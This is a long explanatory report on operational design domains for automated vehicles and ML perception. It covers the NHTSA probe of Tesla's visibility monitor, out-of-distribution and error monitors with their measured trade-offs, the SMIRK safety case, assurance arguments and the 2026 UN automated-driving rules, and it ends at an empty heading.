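Tesla began work on an update in June 2024. Its own analysis was that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA suspects there were more crashes, because gaps in Tesla's data and labels made them hard to identify. The nine known crashes therefore show that the monitor can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

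In March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can seek a recall. Just Auto, citing Reuters, puts the number of vehicles at 3.2 million. News outlets had reported neither a recall nor a closure of the case by early December 2026. The agency has expressed concerns but has so far not found the system defective.

The latest public step is a letter of 2 July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. Its questions would suit almost any ODD monitor:

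- How long does the system take to recognise reduced visibility after it first appears, and then to alert the driver?
- How much time passes between the alert and the moment the system disengages?
- Which conditions can it not recognise at all?
- What confidence threshold triggers an alert, and how many false alarms and missed detections result?
- Did changes meant to reduce false braking cause the system to miss more real cases?

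At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 m for each second of delay. An alert also helps only if the driver notices it. In its letter, NHTSA asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. It also asks about public statements, including Elon Musk's post that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Drivers who believe this have little reason to take over in fog before the car tells them to.

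### Responding to an exit

The easiest response to conditions outside the domain is to refuse to start. If the rain gauge reads 5.4 mm/h, above the limit, when a passenger orders a ride, the taxi stays parked, and nobody has to manage an exit from the domain in traffic. ISO recommends testing this by trying to engage the system outside its ODD.

A moving vehicle may be able to stay inside the ODD by slowing down, as the robotaxi does when rain exceeds 2.5 mm/h, but this does not work for conditions that the ODD excludes at every speed, such as snow.

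A *handover request* is a signal for a person to take over the driving. It suits level 3 systems, but it fails if the person is asleep or needs more time than the monitor allows. It can't work in a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel. In drone trials, the person can be a remote pilot. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024), which used requirements from the air-taxi company Volocopter, describes a test flight in which the monitor reported to the pilot's ground station. Automatic responses were planned for later.

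If no person can take over, the vehicle has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, such as standing at the roadside. The UN texts of 2026 use the more modest term "mitigated risk condition". The risk depends on where the vehicle stops. A parking bay is better than a live lane, but the vehicle has to keep driving for longer to reach it.

The taxi may have to drive outside the ODD before it can park. The rainfall rule avoids this by starting the response early, but nobody can forecast roadworks behind a bend. After detecting them, the taxi needs up to 90 seconds to park and can travel up to 750 m in that time at 30 km/h. The company therefore needs evidence of how the perception function performs beyond the declared limits, for at least as long as the response takes. ISO recommends tests that cross the boundary and tests outside it.

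The response to leaving the domain must also rely only on capabilities that still work. When low sun blinds the cameras, the taxi cannot use them to look for a parking bay. It could use lidar to drive to a stopping place stored in its map, or it could brake in its lane, though the same sun may dazzle the driver behind.

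## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and model errors

Suppose the robotaxi is driving at 28 km/h on a mapped street, in 3 mm/h of rain, with 900 m visibility and 12 lux of light. It meets every limit in its ODD. A pedestrian in a yellow raincoat steps out in front of a lit shop window, and the detector misses the pedestrian. The rain gauge and light meter could not have detected this error, because many different images can occur at the same readings.

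*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in aviation. The network can give a precise answer for an image that looks valid and lies well inside the ODD, even when it has not picked out the runway features it normally relies on.

Two types of monitor are designed to catch such cases. *Out-of-distribution detectors* compare an input with the training data, while *out-of-model-scope detectors* check for signs that the model is wrong. Dario and colleagues classify a monitor as out-of-distribution if it uses only the image, and as out-of-model-scope if it uses the network's internal values or output. Other papers often use "out-of-distribution" for both.

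### Comparing an input with the training data

The simplest method uses a few statistics of the whole image. Dario and colleagues adapted theirs from the monitor in the German drone flights:

1. For every training image, compute the brightness, the saturation, the entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges.
2. Fit a curve to the values of each property and mark its extreme ends, for example the outermost 1%.
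3. In operation, compute the same four properties and reject the image if any of them falls in a marked end.

A check that rejects images with extreme values on any of four properties, such as brightness, will reject about 8% of ordinary images if the cutoffs exclude 1% at each end and the properties are unrelated. It also misses changes to small objects. A pedestrian 16 pixels wide and 40 tall covers 0.08% of an image of 1,024 by 768 pixels. Changing their coat from a brightness of 40 to 200 raises the image's average by about 0.13 levels out of 255, which is too little for a threshold on average brightness to detect.

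An *autoencoder* is a neural network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the input from that list. Engineers train it only on normal data, so it learns to rebuild the patterns common in that data. In operation, the system raises an alarm when the average squared difference between the input and the rebuilt version exceeds a set threshold. *Detecting the Unexpected* (2026) applies this method to bridge sensors, where damage or an unusual load produces signals that the autoencoder rebuilds badly. With street images, averaging over all pixels can again hide errors in rebuilding a small pedestrian.

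*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) argues that autoencoders trained on limited datasets usually learn too little about complex scenes. It instead uses large pre-trained vision models to turn each image into a list of numbers, which gives the image's position in a feature space. A second model learns where the training images are dense in that space, and the monitor rejects new images that fall in sparse regions.

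### Watching the model

A *box monitor* checks the values inside the network. Dario and colleagues record the values in the layer just before the output for each correct detection in the training images. They sort these records into groups and define a box for each group by the lowest and highest value of each unit in the layer. If a new detection's values fall outside every box, the monitor flags it as a probable error. The method is fast and leaves the detector unchanged.

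Confidence scores are easier to use but less trustworthy. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) shows a detector that labelled a giraffe as a horse with a confidence of 0.96. When a detector misses a pedestrian, there may also be no detection to score. Other monitors check for inconsistencies, such as an object that vanishes for one frame or changes from a lorry into a bicycle. These monitors need no knowledge of the network, but they cannot reveal that a detector has missed the same person in every frame, because its output is consistent.

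Valentin and colleagues looked for the features behind a network's output by breaking its internal values down into 512 recurring patterns, such as runway edges or the colours of one image source. A simple classifier that checked for 34 of these patterns separated acceptable from unacceptable images with an AUROC of 0.96. *AUROC* is the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen bad case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, the unacceptable images were crops with all four runway corners outside the frame. The test therefore measured detection of an absent runway, which is easier than detecting that the network has misplaced a visible one.

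### Unfamiliarity as a stand-in for error

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor's purpose is to reject wrong answers. They say researchers adopted the detection of unfamiliar inputs as a substitute because networks tend to do worse on inputs unlike their training data. They object to this substitute on two grounds.

There is no clear point at which an input becomes unfamiliar. Brightening a set of small test photographs step by step lowered a classifier's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%, and any of these steps could be the boundary. By contrast, once someone has labelled an image, the classifier's answer is either right or wrong.

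The other objection applies even when people agree on the boundary. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of original and slightly brightened photographs, and a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs accepts all the originals and rejects all the brightened ones. The model gets about six of every 100 originals wrong, and about 20 of every 100 brightened photographs. The detector therefore misses about a quarter of all errors, and about four-fifths of its rejections discard correct answers.

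Guérin and colleagues simulated perfect detectors of unfamiliar images for two networks and 27 sets of such images. Some sets showed kinds of object the network had no label for, so all its answers on them were wrong. Even with these sets, the detector typically missed more than 7% of all errors, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed more when the images were altered or deliberately manipulated. The ranking of six real monitors also differed depending on whether they were compared by how well they recognised unfamiliar images or by how many errors they caught.

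The experiments used small photographs with one label each, so the percentages do not carry over to driving. The reasoning still applies, because any network makes some errors on familiar inputs and gets some unfamiliar ones right. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) adds that many detectors measure whether the network's features are unusual or its output is unconfident, rather than whether the input is unfamiliar. A network may give an unfamiliar object ordinary features because it never learned to distinguish that object from familiar ones.

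There is still a case for rejecting unfamiliar inputs. Guérin and colleagues could tell when rejecting a brightened photograph wasted a correct answer because they had the label. A developer who has never tested a detector in snow has no evidence that its answers there are reliable.

Monitors that learn from labelled errors have a related weakness, in that they can lose most of their advantage over monitors based on unfamiliarity when images don't resemble the ones they learned from. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a monitor to predict when a detector will miss a person in everyday photographs. With the false-alarm rate set to 5%, the detector found 84.5% of people in the images the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% overall. With three monitors based on unfamiliarity, it found only about 65%. On six sets of unusual images, including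 sketches, tattoos and bad weather, the trained monitor averaged 34.2%, barely above the 32.8% of a monitor that measures distance to the nearest training images.

### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues compared three kinds of monitor on one task. They trained a small version of YOLOv5, a fast object detector, for 20 rounds on LARD images inside the declared landing cone. They then tested it on 2,212 synthetic images, each showing one of 79 other runways. They counted the detector as wrong on an image if it missed the runway, placed its box too inaccurately or reported a runway that was not there.

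The system runs three monitors in series and uses an answer only if none of them rejects it. Two are the image-statistics monitor and the box monitor described above. The third, the *landing-cone monitor*, compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the six declared ranges.

Three metrics, each a share of all images, describe the result:

- *Safety gain* is the share that is wrong and rejected.
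- *Residual hazard* is the share that is wrong and accepted.
- *Availability cost* is the share that is correct and rejected.

Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the detector's error rate without a monitor, which is 20.2% here. The table's last column is calculated from the published figures. A monitor that rejected images at random would score about 20% in that column.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Wrong among rejected |
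|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| Landing cone | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image statistics | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Box monitor | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| Cone and statistics | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 21% |
| Cone and box | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27% |
| Statistics and box | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 26% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Using all three monitors reduces wrong answers that reach the rest of the system from 20.2% of images to 10.5%, but it also makes the system discard correct answers on 31.1% of images.

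Much of that improvement comes from using fewer images. Together the monitors reject 40.8% of them, and rejecting the same number at random would have cut the residual hazard to 12.0%. The model is wrong on 17.7% of the images that pass all three monitors, compared with 20.2% of all images.

Dario and colleagues consider the monitors complementary because their combined safety gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. But monitors that rejected images at random, independently of each other, would also produce gains that nearly add up. When the image-statistics monitor joins the other two, it rejects a further 13.1% of images. The model is wrong on about 18% of these, the same proportion as among all the images the other two accepted, so these extra rejections were no better than chance.

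#### Errors inside and outside the landing cone

The figures for the landing-cone monitor also reveal how often the detector failed on each side of the declared boundary. Dario and colleagues do not report this, but it follows from their results:

- Outside the cone, 4.6% of all images were wrong and 15.9% were correct. The error rate there was 4.6 / 20.5, or about 22%.
- Inside the cone, 15.6% of all images were wrong, out of the remaining 79.5%. The error rate there was 15.6 / 79.5, or about 20%.

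The detector's performance differed little across the declared boundary. The difference was 2.8 percentage points, about 1.3 standard errors if the images are independent, so the data are compatible with both no difference and one of about seven points. The box monitor separated good performance from bad much more clearly. The detector was wrong on 38% of the images the monitor rejected and 18% of those it accepted, a gap of about six standard errors. But the monitor rejected only a fifth of the images the detector got wrong.

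One small study is enough to show that a detector can fail nearly as often inside its declared limits as outside them, even when trained only on images from inside, but not to show how common this is. The result comes from a single small detector on synthetic images, and images of the same runway are not independent. If most of the images outside the cone were only slightly outside it, similar error rates would be unsurprising, and the detector might do much worse when the aircraft is far from the cone. The cone is also only the geometric part of the ODD.

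The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. The study reports a recall of 0.781 for the detector. With one runway per image, that means the detector missed the runway in 21.9% of images, yet the study counts only 20.2% of images as wrong. This 1.7-point discrepancy is more than half the gap between the results inside and outside the cone. Dario and colleagues also chose simple monitors to illustrate their categories, so the table is a poor guide to what better monitors could do.

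#### Fog and noise

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues degraded the same 2,212 images in 15 ways. Fog lies outside the declared ODD, which requires clear daylight, but the landing-cone monitor could not detect it because adding fog did not change the aircraft's recorded position. The table gives the results for fog and for random noise such as a faulty camera might produce. RH stands for residual hazard and AC for availability cost.

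| Degradation | Wrong without a monitor | Image statistics: RH | Image statistics: AC | Box monitor: RH | Box monitor: AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24.2% | 15.3% | 31.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Medium fog | 26.1% | 6.2% | 58.7% | 20.4% | 8.6% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 21.3% | 9.0% |
| Light noise | 31.9% | 0% | 67.9% | 28.0% | 11.4% |
| Medium noise | 60.0% | 0% | 40.0% | 56.3% | 14.6% |
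| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 0% | 18.4% | 76.9% | 8.5% |

The image-statistics monitor removes nearly all errors in heavy fog and noise by rejecting nearly every image. In light noise it rejects 99.8% of images, although the detector is right on 68% of them. It discards fewer correct answers as the noise gets heavier only because the detector produces fewer. Dario and colleagues find such a rejection rate acceptable because these degradations are rare in practice. Camera faults may be rare, but fog is common at many airports.

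The box monitor is the most selective of the three on clean images, but in medium noise it does worse than random rejection. It rejects 18% of images, and the detector is wrong on only a fifth of those, compared with 60% of all images. This is probably because the monitor examines only the boxes the detector draws, so it has nothing to examine when noise hides the runway completely. These results support checking the image before checking the model, as Dario and colleagues recommend.

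### False alarms on driving data

Keser and colleagues report better detection of unfamiliar images in driving data. They set each monitor to wrongly reject 5% of familiar street images. The best monitor then missed between 2% and 8% of real images taken in fog, at night or in snow, 16% of images with lost cargo or other hazards on the road, and 35% of images taken in rain.

They also tested whether unfamiliarity predicts errors. They took networks trained on the Cityscapes dataset to label every pixel of a street scene and ran them on images from India. For one network, the average overlap between predicted and true regions was 43.6%. It rose to 46.9% on the more familiar half of the images and to 49.4% on the most familiar quarter. Unfamiliarity therefore predicted errors somewhat, but discarding three-quarters of the images raised the overlap by less than six percentage points.

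An average false-alarm rate can also hide large differences between groups of objects. Lee and colleagues judged individual objects in BDD100K, a large set of driving images. With one threshold for all objects, set to a 5% false-alarm rate overall, the rate ranged from 0% to 36.6% depending on the object's size in the image and whether the edge of the frame cut it off. Their method narrowed the range to between 2.6% and 5.8% by comparing each object only with others of similar size and position. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it missed 24% of the unknown objects from one photo collection and 14% from another. Both collections were everyday photographs, so the test doesn't show how the method handles strange objects on a road. The method can also judge only objects that the detector has found.

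Missed objects are the harder problem. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a monitor for a lidar detector on the nuScenes driving dataset. The monitor summarises the detector network's internal values over four frames, spanning 1.5 seconds, and predicts whether the detector has missed a road user in the corridor ahead. The detector missed at least one such road user in 15% of the 6,019 test frames. The last column below is calculated from the published figures.

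| Bad frames caught | Good frames flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 27% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 22% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 20% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 18% |

At the last setting, an alarm raises the probability of a missed road user only from 15% to 18%. The detector's own confidence did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.44. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, so the highest confidence score in the frame also tends to be higher.

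In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) report AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.91 for camera detectors, but a monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many bad frames. In one of their four tests, the monitor with the highest AUROC missed 21% of the bad frames at its chosen threshold, while an older monitor missed 6%. A high AUROC can also come from an easy pattern in the data. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined monitors that predict when a planned path will differ from a human driver's. For errors in heading, whether the car had been told to turn was enough to predict them with an AUROC of 0.795, because such errors are rare on straight roads. The audit also found that the novelty of the camera image was almost no help in predicting planning failures.

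At a 5% false-alarm rate, a monitor checking ten camera frames a second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. The robotaxi company could require several alarms in a row to filter out isolated mistakes, but an unusual shop window may trigger the monitor for as long as it stays in view. Stopping the taxi at every alarm would make the service unusable and create new hazards. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend using their monitor alongside other signals. The company could have an alarm slow the taxi or save the recording for review, and stop the taxi only when another sensor supports the warning.

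## Assembling and judging the assurance argument

The robotaxi company now has a written ODD, counts of its images in each cell, test results, an estimate of how often its taxis will meet new conditions, and monitors for rain, position and unfamiliar images. The assurance case has to connect all of these to a single top claim. For perception, that claim might be that fewer than one in 500 pedestrian encounters on the streets where the service runs involve a hazardous perception error. A real limit would have to be far lower, but this one keeps the arithmetic simple.

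### Five supporting claims

The top claim is about streets, but most of the evidence is about the ODD, the dataset or the model. Five supporting claims connect that evidence to the top claim.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The ODD matches the place of use | A year of weather records, traffic counts and map data, compared with the ODD | A common condition on these streets that the ODD omits, such as a weekly market |
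| 2. The data cover the ODD | Counts for each cell, including the number of separate drives and people | All the images of cyclists on rainy nights come from two drives |
| 3. The model meets its requirement in each part of the ODD | Results for each cell on real images kept out of training, and on simulated images where the simulator is valid | One cell fails, or copies of test images turn up in the training data |
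| 4. The unknown remainder is tolerable | The rate of new conditions in fresh driving, and a random check of confident outputs | Reviewers find a kind of pedestrian that the detector has been missing unnoticed |
| 5. The taxi detects exits from the ODD and handles them | Tests that cross the boundary, with measured delays and completed stops | The monitor fails in the same conditions as the detector |

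Assurance engineers call the findings in the last column *defeaters*. According to *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), some researchers now use language models to generate them.

A defeater for one claim can also weaken the evidence for another. If traffic counts show twice as many cyclists at night as the company assumed, the weights in its overall error rate are wrong, even though no test result has changed. If the company defined the ODD to fit its own recordings, claim 2 is true by definition, and the argument relies on claim 1 to show that the recordings represent the streets.

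### Combining the error rates

The company can combine its results in one formula:

hazardous error rate = P(in) · *e*_in + P(out) · (1 − *d*) · *e*_out

P(in) and P(out) are the shares of encounters inside and outside the ODD, *e*_in and *e*_out are the error rates there, and *d* is the share of exits the monitor detects. Suppose the taxi is inside its ODD 99% of the time and meets pedestrians at the same rate inside and outside. The detector makes a hazardous error in 0.1% of encounters inside and 30% outside, and the monitor detects 80% of exits. The total is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 0.2 × 30% = 0.159%, which is below the limit of 0.2%. Missed exits account for 0.06 percentage points of this, or 38%, although the taxi spends only 1% of its time outside the ODD.

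The formula leaves out several things that an assessor should look for.

| Change to the example | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 0.159% |
| 5% of encounters after a detected exit still involve a hazardous error, because the taxi is looking for a place to stop | 0.199% |
| 0.4% of encounters inside the ODD involve untested conditions, and the detector fails in 10% of those | 0.198% |
| The detector fails in 60% of encounters during missed exits, not 30% | 0.219% |
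| All three of these changes | 0.298% |
| The monitor detects 95% of exits | 0.114% |
| The error rate inside the ODD halves | 0.110% |

The 60% row shows a mistake that is likely in practice. The error rate *e*_out has to be measured only over exits that the monitor missed. A company that measures it over all exits will underestimate it if the monitor and the detector tend to fail together, as Tesla's did in glare and dust. The formula also leaves out false alarms, so a monitor that stopped the taxi at every corner would get an excellent score even if most of the stops were unnecessary.

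The company can use the last two rows to decide what to work on. Here, improving the monitor from 80% to 95% helps almost as much as halving the detector's error rate.

Each input is an estimate, so the company also has to state its confidence in the total. As with separate claims for micro-ODDs, it might need 99% confidence in each of the five claims to be 95% confident that they all hold. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) writes the claims for an automated parking system in a formal notation, from which software can compute confidence values for the whole safety case.

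### From a safety target to a miss rate

The robotaxi's limit of one in 500 is arbitrary. A real limit has to come from the safety target for the whole system. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes how engineers analyse the ways each learned component could contribute to a hazard and derive that component's requirements from the analysis.

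Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through this step for an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign:

1. Pilots watch for the signs themselves, so a missing or false warning counts as a minor failure. Aviation guidance allows one of these per 1,000 flight hours.
2. The camera, the network and the warning display share this allowance. The network's share, after allowing for two signs per flight, is two failures in 10,000 taxi operations.
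3. The network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign. The software confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six, so a failure takes at least seven misses.
4. If the network misses each image with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a failure is the sum of C(12, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ for *i* from 7 to 12. This reaches two in 10,000 when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives about one failure in 20,000.
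5. The test must be able to distinguish 0.1 from 0.124. Pai allows an error of half the difference, 0.012, with a 0.1% chance of exceeding it. A general statistical bound then gives 26,393 independent test images.

A network that misses one image in ten could therefore support a system that misses one sign in 20,000. But step 4 assumes that the network misses each image independently, and twelve images of the same sign, taken moments apart, are nearly alike. Suppose the network never recognises 1% of signs, perhaps because their paint has faded, and misses 9% of images of the others. Its average miss rate is 9.9%, which meets the requirement, but the system misses at least one sign in 100, which is at least 50 times the limit.

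Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but says that the argument assumes independence only to set the requirements. Developers must then verify the system on real sequences of images, against both the limit per taxi operation and the limit per image. This answer is sound, but verifying the system this way requires a much larger test. Showing a failure rate below two in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure. At 12 images per approach, 26,393 images would cover only about 2,200 approaches.

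The ODD affects this calculation through *p*, which is an average over the images the network receives. If the aircraft starts using airports with more faded signs, *p* changes even if the network stays the same. Pai therefore wants the ODD to describe how often different inputs occur, including abnormal ones, and the rest of the system to keep images from outside the ODD from reaching the network. The derivation covers only missed signs, and Pai notes that leaving out false detections makes the requirements too optimistic.

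### SMIRK, a published safety case

Companies rarely publish a complete safety case. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published one in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), along with the code and 185 GB of data. It covers the machine-learning component of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that brakes for pedestrians on simulated country roads. When SMIRK's radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an autoencoder compares that part of the image with the training data, and SMIRK brakes only if they are similar enough.

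The team used AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. Its six stages cover the scope of the argument, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a written argument and its evidence, and the whole process produces 34 documents. Developers may have to return to an earlier stage. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), which adapts AMLAS to systems that learn by trial and error, gives the example of developers returning to the data stage after a model fails verification.

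#### The domain and the data

Borg and colleagues kept the ODD as small as they could. It permits a single-lane rural road with clear markings, clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, speeds up to 70 km/h and no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

Scripts produced 616 scenarios for each of eight simulated people by varying their speed, direction and distance. Another 100 scenarios showed simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, for which SMIRK should not brake. The team used each person in only one dataset. It trained the network on two men and a woman, and a separate company ran the final verification on a businesswoman, a boy and a male construction worker.

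#### The results

The table gives three of the requirements and the verification results.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the out-of-distribution check |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% (330) | 0.015% (23) |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% (165) | 3.2% (2,927) |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test | 0.13% | 2.3% |

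The detector meets the first requirement only with the check, which makes it miss nearly 18 times as many pedestrians within 50 m. In their hazard analysis, Borg and colleagues judge that a driver can still brake for a pedestrian whom SMIRK misses, but cannot counteract an unnecessary emergency stop. The first judgement does not hold in a robotaxi, where a check that prevents braking for an unfamiliar pedestrian would be dangerous.

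The third row contains a defeater. The written requirement is that in 99% of five-image sequences, the detector misses a pedestrian in at most one image, so only 1% of sequences may have two or more misses. The verification used a limit of 3%, and the final result was 2.3%, so the detector with its check passes the test but fails the written requirement.

Almost all the extra misses were also images of one person, the construction worker. The check raised the number of missed images of him from 54 to 2,600, and of the businesswoman from 74 to 87. He is within the ODD, but the training data included nobody like him, so the autoencoder probably rejected images of him as too different from that data. Readers can't see this from the overall miss rate of 3.2% or from the results' label for him, "male pedestrians".

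The verification set has 208,884 images but only three people. Even if the detector had found all three every time, that would count as only three independent successes, and the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate across other people's appearances would be 63%.

The team then ran the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen so that every pair of conditions appeared at least once. SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, a pedestrian 20 m away ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and the car had hardly slowed when it hit them. Because these collisions happened even though the perception component worked correctly, a claim about perception cannot replace a claim about collisions.

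#### The limits of the argument

Borg and colleagues state that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The simulated scenes contain only scripted objects, so the network was trained on very few objects other than pedestrians. All pedestrians give the same radar signal and all simple shapes share a different one, which may have affected the system tests. The autoencoder was unreliable within 10 m, so the team switched it off there.

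SMIRK's evidence for the five claims is strongest on data coverage and on results for each group, because the scripts record exactly what each image contains. Claim 1 is easy to satisfy because the place of use is the simulator, but satisfying it is little evidence about a real road. The same is true of claim 4, because few unexpected things happen in a scripted world.

Claim 5 has little support. An early version of the autoencoder processed the whole image and showed promise at detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but it could not pick out the simple shapes. The team then limited it to the area around a detected pedestrian. It now runs only after the detector has found something, so it gives no warning when fog hides a pedestrian completely.

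The project's industrial partners were reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, so the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what. An assessor of a real product would need that record to find out who is responsible for each claim.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulation approved two texts on automated driving, with matching technical requirements for two groups of countries. Neither has yet made a safety case compulsory everywhere.

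Global Technical Regulation 26 entered the UN's global registry that day, with votes from China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, among others (GlobalAutoRegs reproduces the session record). It takes effect only through national law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country that has signed the underlying agreement should start the process of adopting some or all of the regulation, and must give notice and a reason if it cannot.

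Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, calls it a draft. It becomes law unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months, so the earliest it can become law is the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, however, said the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month.

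Under both texts, a manufacturer must run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitor its vehicles after release. It must also submit a safety case showing that the system can safely perform the whole driving task. UN News adds that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver and pose no unreasonable risk. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's summary of the January draft, notes that the draft sets no single performance figure as a pass mark. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that a Japanese delegate who helped lead the drafting told the forum that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

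The manufacturer therefore has to justify its own limits for perception, and the authority has to judge that justification, taking the ODD into account. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists an annex on ODD analysis in the draft of Regulation 185. In April 2026, WMG, a research department at the University of Warwick, submitted two proposals to change the guidance on one paragraph about the safety case. The first, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would add traffic density and types of moving object to the things a manufacturer should check for novelty. The second, which GlobalAutoRegs lists separately, would clarify that the values of ODD attributes can depend on each other, as can the attributes themselves. The robotaxi's lower speed limit in rain is an example of a dependency between values.

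The guidance is not final either. The forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Meanwhile, governments have started to list gaps in the rules. Papers for an October 2026 meeting in Sydney, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, include several that affect the five claims:

- The United Kingdom found requirements with no matching instructions for assessing them, and instructions with no matching requirement.
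- It also found that the texts do not define "area of operation", which makes it harder to compare an ODD with the place of use.
- Another British paper asks what a vehicle should record after it leaves its ODD, and whether the automated feature should then switch off.
- Japan wants to examine end-to-end systems, in which a single model does everything from perception to decisions.

End-to-end systems are a problem for claim 3. A model that turns camera images directly into driving actions may never output pedestrian detections, so nobody can count the pedestrians it missed. The developer would have to state the requirement in terms of driving, for example that the car stops for a pedestrian in its path. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* addresses one family of these systems, whose models take in images and language and output driving actions.

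UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, is also built around the safety case. It has long lists of topics, including the ODD and machine learning, that the developer must address or justify leaving out, and it calls for independent assessment. Like the UN texts, it leaves the developer to propose and defend the acceptable level of risk. A company can address every topic with weak evidence, so the assessor has to examine the evidence itself.

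### Questions for an assessor

1. **Do all the results concern the same versions?** The ODD, the training data, the model on the onboard computer and the monitors all change. A test of last month's detector does not support a claim about this month's.
2. **Does each test use the limit in the written requirement?** In SMIRK's case, comparing two numbers is enough to find the discrepancy.
3. **Is the error rate per image, per pedestrian or per trip?** If the top claim is about pedestrians, the company needs results for whole encounters.
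4. **How many different people, places and drives are behind each figure?** The number of images can be hundreds of thousands when the number of people is three.
5. **How do the results for each group change when the monitors are on?** A monitor can improve the average while rejecting nearly all the images of one kind of person.
6. **What could disable the detector and its monitor together?** They may share a camera, a computer, a power supply or a gap in their training data.
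7. **Where did the probability of being outside the ODD come from?** Test drivers who stay at home in bad weather will record too few exits.
8. **What result would have made the company withdraw the claim, and when did it write that down?** If the limit first appears in the test report, the company may have chosen it to fit the result.

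## Narrowing and widening the domain in service

An assurance case describes one version of the ODD, but operators keep changing the ODD once a service is running. They narrow it by excluding a type of road or stopping in bad weather, and widen it by adding a city or a season. Many of these changes don't alter the neural network, so in the claim that *inside domain D, function f meets requirement R with confidence C*, D changes while f stays the same.

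Narrowing an ODD makes people safer only if it keeps vehicles out of the excluded conditions. In an earlier example, a detector made 215 errors in 100,000 cases, 80 of them in rare conditions that accounted for 1,000 of the cases. If the company removed those conditions from its ODD but vehicles still encountered them as often, the detector would make 135 errors in the 99,000 cases inside the ODD and still make the other 80 outside it.

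| After the change | Errors in the same 100,000 cases |
|---|---|
| Taxis drive in the rare conditions as before | 215 |
| Taxis avoid 80% of the rare cases | 151 |
| Taxis avoid all of them | 135 |

The error rate *inside the ODD* falls from 0.215% to 0.136% in all three rows, including the first, where nobody is any safer.

Widening the domain adds cells that need their own evidence. If the company adds snow, which makes up 5% of its driving, and the detector fails in 4% of snowy cases, the overall error rate rises from 0.215% to about 0.40%. A detector that met a requirement in the old domain can therefore fail it in the new one.

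### The flood recall

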